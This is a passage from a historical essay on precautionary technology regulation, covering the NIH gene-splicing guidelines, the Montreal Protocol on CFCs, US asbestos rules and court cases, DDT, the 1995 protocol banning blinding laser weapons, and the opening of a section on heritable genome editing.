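The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, wrote that an NIH committee worked on them for a year and a half before the agency's director announced them on 23 June 1976.

The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, which NIH described as an ordinary laboratory with standard equipment, to P4, a laboratory specially built for epidemic germs, where researchers wore protective clothing. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. One weakened strain of *E. coli* needed nutrients that it would not find in the human gut, and bile salts killed it. The middle of the three biological levels required that no more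 than one cell in 100 million be able to keep the spliced DNA going outside the laboratory.

Two moderate barriers can together make a strong one. Suppose a technician spills a litre of culture holding 100 billion bacteria, and the laboratory's cabinets and filters stop all but one in a million. Then 100,000 get out. If one in 100 million of those can survive with its spliced DNA, the expected number of survivors is

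100,000 × (1 ÷ 100,000,000) = 0.001,

or one survivor for every thousand such spills. The sum assumes that the barriers fail independently. It would be far too optimistic if, for example, a careless laboratory also let its weakened strain mix with a healthy one.

The 1976 guidelines also forbade five kinds of work. Scientists could not splice DNA from the more dangerous germs, make bacteria produce potent toxins such as botulinum, or deliberately release an organism with spliced DNA into the environment. They could not make plant diseases worse, or give germs resistance to a useful drug unless the germs were known to acquire it naturally. They also needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, because any risk grows with the size of the batch.

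These rules bound only institutions that took NIH money. Those that broke them could lose their grants, which universities feared more than most fines. Companies complied voluntarily, and several bills to extend the rules to them failed in Congress.

### How the rules loosened

Evidence soon began to suggest that gene splicing was less dangerous than feared. In 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that it would not plausibly turn K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into an epidemic germ, because K-12 had lost too many of the traits a gut bacterium needs. Geneticists discovered in the same year that most animal genes contain long interruptions, which bacteria cannot edit out. A bacterium that picked up a stray animal gene was therefore unlikely to make a working product from it. NIH scientists also tested one of the original fears by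 putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice rarely became infected, and the virus itself was far more infectious than its DNA inside a bacterium.

NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments at the start of 1979 and again in 1980. By 1982 it had exempted most routine work and dropped the outright bans. That year American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. In a 1983 history of the guidelines, NIH official Bernard Talbot still described the risks of the research as hypothetical.

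The guidelines remain in force in a milder form. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), they bind every institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research. The 1976 rules forbade deliberately making a germ resistant to a drug where that could undermine treatment. The current rules allow it if both NIH and a local committee approve the work before it starts.

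The original rules were easier to loosen because they were guidelines, which an agency could revise without a vote in Congress, and because the people who knew the evidence best wanted them loosened. It is harder to say whether the strict phase was worthwhile. Gene splicing has caused no epidemic, but later evidence suggests that none was likely. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. But the precautions delayed research by a few years at most, and nobody in 1974 could have known which side was right.

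### Scientists as their own judges

Critics complained from the beginning that scientists were writing the rules for their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium and lifted it, although the consequences would affect everyone. NIH had a similar conflict of interest, because it both promoted the research and policed it. The objection has lasted partly because people often propose Asilomar as a model for other fields, including AI.

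In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier gene-splicing experiments while a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, considered whether to allow them. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. This was only one panel in a university town, but its recommendation suggests that self-interest was not the main reason the Asilomar scientists preferred safeguards to a ban.

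The narrow agenda is a more serious problem. Asilomar's organisers left out biological weapons and the deliberate alteration of human genes, which lawmakers took up decades later when they debated heritable genome editing. Berg defended this choice by saying that accidents were the urgent question and the meeting had only a few days. But safety cabinets and weakened bacteria do nothing to stop a government that wants its germs to survive and spread. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and the Soviet weapons programme went on to breed germs that resisted antibiotics, which was close to one of the kinds of experiment the 1974 letter had asked researchers to postpone.

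### Phasing out CFCs

Nobody could contain the gas from a spray can. CFCs, which companies also used in refrigerators and to make foam, had replaced poisonous and flammable refrigerants in the 1930s and seemed exceptionally safe, because they react with almost nothing. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, pointed out that this was the trouble. The gases last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine, which attacks the ozone that shields the ground from the same light:

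Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years on average and CFC-12 for about 100, so the damage continues for decades after production ends.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when other propellants and simple pumps were already cheap. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, and international talks moved slowly until 1985, when British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were the cause.

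Governments at first agreed only that industrial countries would freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. As the science became clearer and substitutes improved, they changed the target in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

The limits applied to a weighted total, in which each tonne counted according to how much ozone it destroys. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-115 a weight of 0.6, so a country that used 100 tonnes of each started with

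(100 × 1) + (100 × 0.6) = 160 weighted tonnes,

and had to come down to 80. It could halve its use of both gases, or keep all its CFC-115 and cut CFC-11 to 20 tonnes. Industry could make the easiest changes first.

Some uses had no substitute when the deadline came. Asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel the medicine, and patients could not stop using their inhalers. Governments could therefore ask the other parties for an essential-use exemption. They had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and that no acceptable alternative was feasible. They also had to try to reduce emissions and use up existing stocks before anyone made more. The exemptions for inhalers shrank as drug companies introduced new propellants, and ended in the 2010s.

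Two other provisions drew in countries that might have stayed outside and taken over the CFC business. Parties could not trade in CFCs with non-parties, which would lose customers and suppliers. From 1990, richer countries have also paid into a fund that covers the extra cost to developing countries of converting their factories. China and India had refused to join without such help. The fund has spent more than $4 billion, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

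### What the producers wanted

A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. For years DuPont argued that the science did not justify further controls, but in 1986 it backed an international limit, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Because there were few producers, regulators had few factories to watch. The same companies were also best placed to sell the replacements.

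The prospect of a ban on CFCs helped create the substitutes that made a ban affordable. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, but largely stopped around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded and nobody would pay more for a replacement. It resumed the work in 1986, when regulation looked likely. This approach worked for CFCs because chemists already had promising candidates, and lawmakers cannot count on that with other technologies.

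The first generation of replacements still destroyed some ozone, and governments are now phasing them out as well. The second generation, HFCs, does not harm ozone but warms the climate, so in 2016 the parties agreed to cut HFC use by more than 80 per cent over the following decades. Sunstein's warning that a precaution can carry its own risks applies here, but the parties could correct the problem because the treaty let them add new gases.

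### Finding the cheats in the air

The amount of chlorine in the stratosphere has been falling since the late 1990s. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

Scientists who track the gases can also detect cheating, with a sum much like the one that nuclear inspectors use:

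emissions = natural loss + change in the amount in the air.

In the early 2010s, the air held about 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroyed about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total fell by only 46,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released about 54,000 tonnes that year. Some emissions were expected because old foam and refrigerators leak, but those leaks should slowly decline. In 2018, American government scientists reported that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production.

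Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that roughly half of the increase, and perhaps more, came from eastern China. A campaign group found foam manufacturers there using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China stepped up its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise. Detection had taken several years and relied on monitoring stations that happened to be downwind. Even so, this is better verification than the Biological Weapons Convention has ever had, because a government cannot hide the evidence when a factory releases thousands of tonnes of a gas.

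### Asbestos and the least burdensome rule

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and manufacturers put it into insulation, cement, clothing and brakes. People who breathe in the fibres can develop lung cancer, the scarring disease asbestosis, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen, often decades later. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 and concluded that no level of exposure was free of risk. In 1986, EPA officials considered, among other options, banning some products quickly and phasing out the rest over ten years through permits. In 1989 they chose to ban most asbestos products in three stages.

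The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban two years later. The statute required the agency to control an unreasonable risk "using the least burdensome requirements", and a complete ban was the most burdensome option it listed. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, held that the agency therefore had to show that each milder measure, such as warning labels or stricter workplace rules, would be inadequate. The EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation under the act, which in the worked comparison of bans and permits is the existing permit regime. The court wanted the ban compared with the best available permit regime.

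The judges also objected to the agency's numbers. The EPA expected the whole rule to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether the agency discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. But brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the EPA hoped to prevent, and some of the other bans looked very expensive by its own figures.

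| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban ($ million) | Cost per life saved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | About 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |

These figures partly reflect the EPA's method. It counted only lives saved up to the year 2000 and treated any saved later as an unmeasured extra benefit. This left out much of the benefit, because the disease takes decades to appear. Smith criticised the short period but refused to let the agency use the uncounted lives to justify unlimited costs.

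The EPA's case was also weak on substitutes. New cars already had brakes without asbestos, and the judge suggested that he might have upheld a ban on asbestos in those if the agency had properly considered milder measures. But older cars had been designed for asbestos brakes, and a study that the EPA itself had commissioned raised doubts about whether replacement brakes without asbestos would stop them safely. The plastic pipe that would replace asbestos pipe was made from a chemical that causes cancer. Where no substitute existed, the agency argued that a ban would encourage companies to invent one, much as DuPont was then doing for CFCs. The court agreed that this can happen, but required a stronger case for such bans than the agency had made.

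Each of these criticisms is reasonable on its own, but together they required the EPA to calculate the costs and benefits of every lesser measure for every product, after ten years of work and more than a hundred studies. The ruling left in place a ban on new uses and on products that had already disappeared from the market. According to Rothschild (2024), the law was long considered a dead letter because the agency gave up trying to use it to ban existing chemicals.

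American companies nevertheless stopped using most asbestos. Consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred a year by the early 2020s, largely because injured workers sued. The same Fifth Circuit had opened the way for these suits in 1973, when it let an insulation worker recover damages from manufacturers. The lawsuits reduced asbestos use when the regulator could not, but only after workers had been harmed. They also bankrupted many of the companies that owed compensation, so firms with too few assets to pay their victims, the problem Shavell described, were common in this industry.

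### The 2024 rule and its survival

In 2016 Congress removed the words "least burdensome" from the statute. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* explains that the EPA now picks high-priority chemicals, evaluates their risks and decides whether those risks are unreasonable. If they are, it must regulate "to the extent necessary" to remove the unreasonable risk. The agency can no longer consider cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, but it must still do so when choosing a remedy.

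The EPA used the new power in March 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. These included brake parts, gaskets and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. The chlorine makers had an alternative technology but needed time to rebuild their plants, so the rule permits most of them to keep using asbestos for five years and some for as many as twelve. It also limits workers' exposure in the meantime.

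The Trump administration said in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, a process that could have taken two and a half years. E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* reported that it dropped the plan three weeks later. The lawsuits over the rule continued. At the hearing in June 2026, the government's lawyer told the judges that if the agency could not ban asbestos, "it's unclear under what circumstances EPA could ever ban a chemical," according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), a campaign group that was suing for a stricter rule.

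On 19 November 2026 Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, dismissed every challenge without ruling on the merits, because none of the petitioners had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members. The ban, which the chemical industry had called excessive and unions and health groups had called too weak, stands as written. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that it is the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal, and that it does nothing about the asbestos already in buildings. A new lawsuit would be difficult because the law allows challenges only within 60 days after a rule appears.

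Its legal basis is still uncertain, because the judges never examined the evidence. Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court had examined the evidence for the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint stripping. That rule had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed 13 under strict controls (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The panel threw out the whole rule, including the controls on permitted uses. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) stresses the court's demand for "substantial evidence", a higher standard than most American agencies face. Congress had kept that standard when it removed another burden of proof in 2016.

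### Countries that banned asbestos earlier

Iceland banned most asbestos in 1983, and several other European countries followed over the next decade. France banned it from the start of 1997, with temporary exceptions for uses that had no safer substitute. The European Union agreed in 1999 on a general ban that would take full effect in 2005. Australia's ban took effect at the end of 2003.

Canada, then a large exporter, had supported the American industry in the 1991 case. It now challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization, making a similar argument that a ban was unnecessary because careful handling could control the danger. In 2001 the organisation's appeal judges rejected this argument, ruling that France was entitled to try to stop the disease altogether and that the evidence did not show controlled use would do so. A factory can install ventilation and train its staff,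 but a plumber who drills into an old wall may not know that it contains asbestos.

The American and French governments relied on much the same medical evidence. In the United States, the agency had to prove that safeguards would fail, whereas in the trade case it mattered that nobody had proved they would work. The American court also considered the cost of each life saved, while the trade judges let France choose how much risk to accept. Canada itself banned asbestos in 2018, after its last mines had closed.

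### DDT and the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers chemicals that last for years in the environment and build up in the bodies of animals and people. It lists some for elimination, including the pesticide aldrin and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs, and others for restriction. Negotiators put the insecticide DDT on the restricted list because health workers sprayed it inside houses to kill the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Farmers may not use it, but a government may allow it for disease control if it notifies the other parties, follows the World Health Organization's guidelines and has no safe, effective and affordable alternative locally. South Africa had recently lacked an effective alternative. It replaced DDT with other insecticides in 1996, but one important species of mosquito turned out to be resistant to them. Malaria cases rose several-fold, and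 the government brought DDT back in 2000.

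## Blinding laser weapons, 1986 to today

Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had issued them in large numbers, whereas they restricted CFCs, asbestos and DDT after decades of use. The ban is Protocol IV of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that lets its members add rules for one kind of weapon at a time. Campaigners often cite the ban as proof that a pre-emptive ban can work, and sceptics reply that few armies wanted the weapon anyway.

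Armies had used other lasers since the mid-1960s. A range finder measures the distance to a target by timing a pulse of light, and a designator marks a spot for a guided bomb to steer towards. Both can injure eyes by accident. Light with a wavelength between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres passes easily through the front of the eye to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back (Peters, *Blinding Laser Weapons*, 1996). The eye concentrates the beam by a factor of 100,000 or more, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), so a blinding weapon needs little energy. It damages the retina before anyone can blink. Goggles can block one known wavelength, but an attacker can use a laser that emits several.

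### The Red Cross meetings

Sweden raised the subject in the 1970s but won little support. In 1986 it joined Switzerland in proposing that an international Red Cross conference condemn the use of lasers against people. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that a few states with an interest in the weapons opposed the wording, while most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer at the ICRC and took part in the later negotiations.

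ICRC staff began following the military press, found that the weapons were real, and brought experts together four times between 1989 and 1991. After a general meeting in June 1989, laser and eye specialists studied the likely injuries. Surgeons and psychiatrists then compared blindness with other war wounds. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the law with some of the scientists.

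The doctors reported that no treatment could repair a retina burned by a laser. People get 80 to 90 per cent of their sensory stimulation through sight, and no artificial eye can replace it. One psychiatrist argued that sight also organises the other senses, so losing it is worse than losing one sense out of five. The specialists expected severe depression among the blinded. They also expected more combat stress among soldiers who had not been hit, because a laser weapon is silent and its beam may be invisible.

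Opponents of a treaty said it was better to be blind than dead. In 1988 American army lawyers concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser caused no unnecessary suffering. They considered the injury more humane than those from comparable weapons, and pointed out that many ordinary wounds also outlast a war. The lawyers were applying the St Petersburg test of needless suffering, but they made the wrong comparison. Rifles and similar weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, according to Peters, and about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. A soldier hit by ordinary fire is therefore more likely to recover than to die. Human Rights Watch also expected troops to blind an enemy first and then shoot him. The lawyers' argument is stronger for peacekeepers who would otherwise fire into a crowd, though permanent blindness is still a terrible injury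 to inflict on a looter.

The experts disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding lasers, but most wanted a specific treaty. The ICRC then found that many government officials readily accepted limits to protect civilians but saw no reason to limit what an army does to enemy soldiers in battle.

### Two weapons close to production

In February 1993 France asked for a conference to review the 1980 convention, mainly because of the harm landmines were doing. The agenda had room for new protocols only because Sweden kept pressing for it. At a preparatory meeting in August 1994, 12 of the 13 countries that spoke favoured a ban on using lasers to blind. By January 1995 the ban had 25 supporters. Only the United States opposed any protocol on the subject, but the conference was likely to require consensus, so one determined opponent could block it.

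That spring a Chinese state company, Norinco, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber", also called the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. The sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as one of the main uses. The device weighed about 73 pounds with its tripod. According to Norinco's specifications, it could injure the naked eye at a range of two to three kilometres, and at up to five if the victim was looking through a sight with 7x magnification.

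The American equivalent was the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. It was officially meant to find and jam enemy optical equipment. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 of them at $85,000 to $100,000 each. By one estimate, the United States had already spent more than $400 million on laser weapons of this kind without bringing one fully into service. Doswald-Beck thinks the two devices helped the campaign, because officials who had expected such weapons only in the distant future could now read sales literature for them.

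### The American reversal

The ICRC had sent governments a thick volume of its experts' findings, and in September 1994 it sent an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Medical associations, veterans' groups and organisations of blind people joined the appeal. In Washington, Senator Patrick Leahy and two members of the House of Representatives asked the administration to support a ban. President Clinton replied in February 1995 that negotiations on lasers might distract from the more urgent problem of landmines. Peters, who worked for Human Rights Watch, finds this unconvincing because the same three politicians were leading the campaign against landmines.

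In May 1995 Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, many of which the public had not known about. The report led to press coverage and, according to Doswald-Beck, helped prompt a high-level review in the Pentagon. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, urging him to prohibit deliberate blinding.

The Army nevertheless signed a $16.8 million contract for its first laser rifles on 31 August. The next day Perry announced that the Department of Defense prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them. Human Rights Watch suspected that officials, who described the new rifle as a weapon against optics, had chosen those words to protect it. But on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were settling the text of the protocol, the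 Pentagon cancelled the rifle, although the wording of its own policy did not require this.

### The protocol, article by article

Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind spectacles or contact lenses. The Americans had brought the phrase from Perry's policy, but delegates disagreed about what it meant. France understood "specifically" as "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. Britain preferred "primarily". The Americans said that a weapon would be illegal even if blinding was only one of its functions, and the ICRC urged the delegates to put that in the text. The article therefore covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a second use, such as jamming sensors, does not exempt a weapon designed to blind.

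The same article forbids parties to transfer such weapons to anyone. Austria argued for this because a party could otherwise sell them to a country outside the protocol, which would be free to use them. Some delegations feared that adding another topic would slow the talks, and their governments agreed to the transfer ban only in the last days of negotiation.

Article 2 deals with all other military lasers. An earlier draft forbade the use of any laser beam to blind people "as a method of warfare". Britain and the United States objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a range finder might face a war crimes charge. Germany replied that soldiers were more likely to be blinded than prosecuted, and proposed a ban on ordering troops to blind people. China thought that too weak, because a soldier could still blind people on his own initiative. The delegates eventually placed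 the duty on governments, which must take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness whenever their forces use lasers. These precautions must include training troops, and some delegates suggested that governments could also buy eye-safe range finders.

Article 3 excludes blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. Delegates added the reference to optical equipment in private talks on the evening of 3 October, apparently to win over governments that had doubts about Article 2. That reference is the weakest point in the text. A laser that disables a tank's camera does not blind a gunner watching a screen, but a laser aimed at binoculars passes through the glass without damaging it and reaches the eye in a more concentrated form. Doswald-Beck and Peters both argue that nobody could call such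 an injury incidental. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, concluded that the letter of the law protected only the naked eye. Doswald-Beck's reading makes better sense of the word "incidental", but a weapon designed solely to blind people through binoculars might still fall outside the ban, because Article 1 covers only weapons designed to blind unaided eyes.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to acuity below 20/200. A person at that limit must stand 20 feet away to see what people with normal sight can see from 200. An eye specialist whom the ICRC had brought to Vienna told delegates that acuity was the wrong measure for lasers, because it records how blurred a person's sight is, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Several delegations insisted on a number anyway, so that people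 could tell whether someone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed a number.

| Type of laser | Position under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed, even in part, to blind unaided eyes permanently | Use and transfer banned |
| Range finder or target designator | Allowed, with feasible precautions against blinding |
| Weapon against cameras and electronic sensors | Allowed, with the same precautions |
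| Weapon used against binoculars or telescopic sights | Disputed |
| Dazzler, designed to impair sight temporarily | Allowed, with the same precautions |

The protocol combines a narrow ban with a permit-and-mitigate rule for the lasers that armies wanted to keep. The rule's conditions are light, since nobody needs a licence and each government decides which precautions are feasible.

### What the delegates left out

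States may still develop, make and store blinding lasers. Ten delegations wanted to ban production, but four opposed a ban, arguing that it would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate one. The committee's German chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. Austria proposed that parties at least consult each other about problems, but this also failed for lack of time. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that parties need not disclose what they hold, and that the protocol does not provide for inspections or sanctions. The CCW Review Conference's *Final Declaration* left production, stockpiling and compliance for possible discussion at later conferences.

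Even the ban on use is hard to monitor, because a victim can report an injury but may not know what the laser was for. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier was looking through a range finder at an Iraqi bunker when he saw a red flash and lost sight in one eye. Doctors found damage consistent with a laser burn, but they could not tell from it whether the Iraqis were using a weapon or only measuring the distance to him.

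### Lasers and landmines at the same conference

The Vienna conference opened on 25 September 1995, mainly to tighten the convention's existing rules on landmines and to consider the new protocol on lasers. It adopted the laser protocol by consensus on 13 October and put off the landmine changes until the following year.

Landmines had received far more attention than blinding lasers. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference of States Parties to Conventional Weapons Convention* (1995), mine victims brought petitions with 1.7 million signatures, and campaigners delivered six tons of shoes to the Austrian parliament to represent people who lose their legs to mines. During the three weeks of talks, mines killed 36 people and wounded 243 in Cambodia alone. Horror and campaigning were not enough to make the delegates deal with mines first.

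The negotiators agreed in principle that landmines should eventually disappear, but the talks broke down over technical standards for the mines that armies would keep in the meantime.

| Issue | Chairman's proposal | Counter-proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Mines that detectors can find | At least eight grams of metal or an equivalent signal, with up to eight years to comply | India: comply "as soon as feasible". China: exempt mines that destroy themselves |
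| Mines scattered from a distance | 95 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days | Russia: 90 per cent |
| Time to meet the self-destruction rules | A limited grace period | Russia: up to 15 years |

If an army scattered 10,000 mines, up to 500 could fail to self-destruct within a month under the chairman's standard, and up to 1,000 under Russia's. Both proposals also required a backup that would eventually disarm the rest, but Russia's set no deadline for it. According to the UN account, the deadlock arose because some states wanted to keep using technologies they produced or already owned in great numbers.

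The comparison between lasers and mines is unusually good evidence, because the governments, the dates and the need for consensus were all the same. The most obvious difference is existing investment. Each increase in the metal content or reliability required of mines meant that some army had to modify or scrap mines it already had, whereas hardly anyone owned a blinding laser. The proposals also differed, because delegates were discussing a ban on lasers but a permit-and-mitigate regime for mines, whose detailed standards gave them more to argue about. That probably does not explain the deadlock, since governments that refused to modify their mines would hardly have agreed to give them up.

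The conference ended in May 1996 with a ban on undetectable anti-personnel mines that allowed a grace period. Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, calculated that this period could last more than a decade and expected the new text to do little to reduce casualties. Governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines soon began negotiating one outside the convention.

### Why the laser ban succeeded

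No protocol could have passed without the United States, so a good explanation has to account for why it changed its mind between January and September 1995. Horror at blinding cannot alone explain the change, because it was just as strong in January. But campaigners based their case on that horror, and American officials had felt it too. In the 1980s, when the Pentagon suspected the Soviet Union of developing blinding lasers, one of its officials called the effect on morale "horrendous".

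The low military value of blinding lasers made the decision easier, though it did not change during those months either. A laser weapon's operator needs a clear line of sight and often cannot tell whether he has hit anyone, and guided weapons could already do most of what the laser was meant to do. Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon policy official, said that many people were uncomfortable with it and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Yet the Army was about to buy thousands of laser weapons, and the Marine Corps wanted a laser weapon of its own by 2002.

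Wealthy armies also had a selfish reason to favour a ban. Their soldiers spend a lot of time looking through sights and binoculars, and the Marine Corps warned that enemy lasers could permanently blind them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, participants at a 1991 Red Cross meeting were told that rich countries would have such weapons to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years, but the ZM-87 was a sign that this period would be much shorter.

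The narrow wording was necessary for agreement. Michael Matheson, who led the American delegation, said at a 2022 UNODA event that limiting the protocol to permanent blindness of the unaided eye had helped persuade reluctant states. But the United States had opposed the January 1995 draft even though it already exempted accidental blinding. The wording determined how far the Americans would go once they had decided to negotiate.

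The campaign and the timing best explain the change. Human Rights Watch published its report just as the Army was deciding whether to start production, so Perry had to choose between buying the weapon and renouncing it. In 1986 most governments did not take the subject seriously. A few years after 1995, the Army might already have had 2,500 laser rifles and soldiers trained to use them. Campaigners succeeded in the short period when the weapon was real enough to alarm people but the Army did not yet depend on it. They would probably still have failed if senior officers had considered the weapon essential.

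### The record since 1995

Within weeks, in a memorandum of November 1995, an American army lawyer argued that governments had meant the protocol to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers and had not made it illegal to blind an individual. Leahy and a colleague protested that this reading would make the protocol meaningless. In May 1996 Perry rejected it and added that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use. The protocol had no inspectorate or consultation procedure, so it was up to politicians in Washington to correct the lawyer's interpretation.

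The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties. Norinco appears to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons for the Current Discussions* (2014) credits the ban with halting both the American and the Chinese weapon. *Precedent for Preemption*, which Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons, states that no army, even in countries outside the protocol, has ever used blinding lasers in a conflict.

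That record is good, but nobody can inspect factories or arsenals to confirm it. It is less certain that blinding lasers had never been used before the ban. FAS repeats a report that Iraqi lasers injured more than 4,000 Iranian soldiers in the 1980s, but gives no evidence for the number. American military medical analysts thought it highly probable that lasers had caused eye injuries in the Iran-Iraq War, possibly from range finders that troops aimed at people. Britain put a laser on warships in the early 1980s to dazzle attacking pilots, and later withdrew it.

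Dazzlers have caused the most trouble since. In 1998 Human Rights Watch (1998) warned of an "explosion" of programmes that might turn out to be "blinding laser weapons in disguise". The difficulty is physical, because a beam that dazzles at one distance can blind at a shorter one. Norinco gave the ZM-87 a range of ten kilometres for temporary blinding and two to three for injury. If a beam spreads steadily and the air is clear, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so an eye 2.5 kilometres away receives light that is

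(10 ÷ 2.5)² = 16

times as intense as at ten kilometres. A soldier who misjudges the distance, or whose target walks towards him, can cause a permanent injury with a device that the protocol allows. A designer can reduce the risk by limiting the power or by adding a range finder that turns the beam down when someone is close.

American troops in Iraq used green dazzlers to warn drivers approaching checkpoints too fast, and the Army again argued that soldiers might otherwise have to shoot. Several governments have also complained about lasers in peacetime. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two of its airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coastguard ship had temporarily blinded members of a Philippine crew, and China replied that its sailors had used only a speed-measuring device and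 a pointer. In November 2025 Britain accused a Russian spy ship of aiming lasers at pilots tracking it. None of these accusations involved permanent blindness or an armed conflict, so they do not show that anyone broke the protocol.

Members of the convention have rarely discussed such problems in depth. At the 2022 event, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch suggested that members feared reopening the negotiations. Peter Herby, a disarmament consultant, thought a review conference could take up dazzling without changing the text.

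Dazzlers also bear on the objection that the ban held only because few armies wanted blinding lasers. Armies that saw a use for aiming light at people's eyes went ahead with devices that the protocol permits. They might have done so because the ban required them to give up little they wanted, as with the explosive bullets of 1868, or because designers were keeping within the protocol's limits. The cancelled American order shows that at least one army would otherwise have bought lasers that the protocol bans. Nobody can tell how many blinding lasers the United States or China would have bought if the Vienna conference had failed on both its tasks.

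## Human cloning and heritable genome editing, 1997 to 2026

On 4 April 1997, eighteen months after diplomats in Vienna banned blinding lasers, European governments opened the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain. It forbids doctors and scientists to alter the genes that people pass on to their descendants, which nobody could do at the time. Scottish scientists had announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, six weeks before the convention opened, and bans on cloning people followed within a year. Britain has since licensed one kind of heritable change while keeping its ban on the others, so the two approaches can be compared.

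### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

A doctor who edits a patient's blood cells changes only that patient. In the sickle cell treatment that British and American regulators approved in 2023, doctors remove the cells that make blood, edit them and put them back. The patient's eggs or sperm still carry the original mutation, so the patient's children can still inherit the disease. Heritable editing changes an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, and the edit is meant to reach every cell of the resulting child, including the child's own eggs or sperm.

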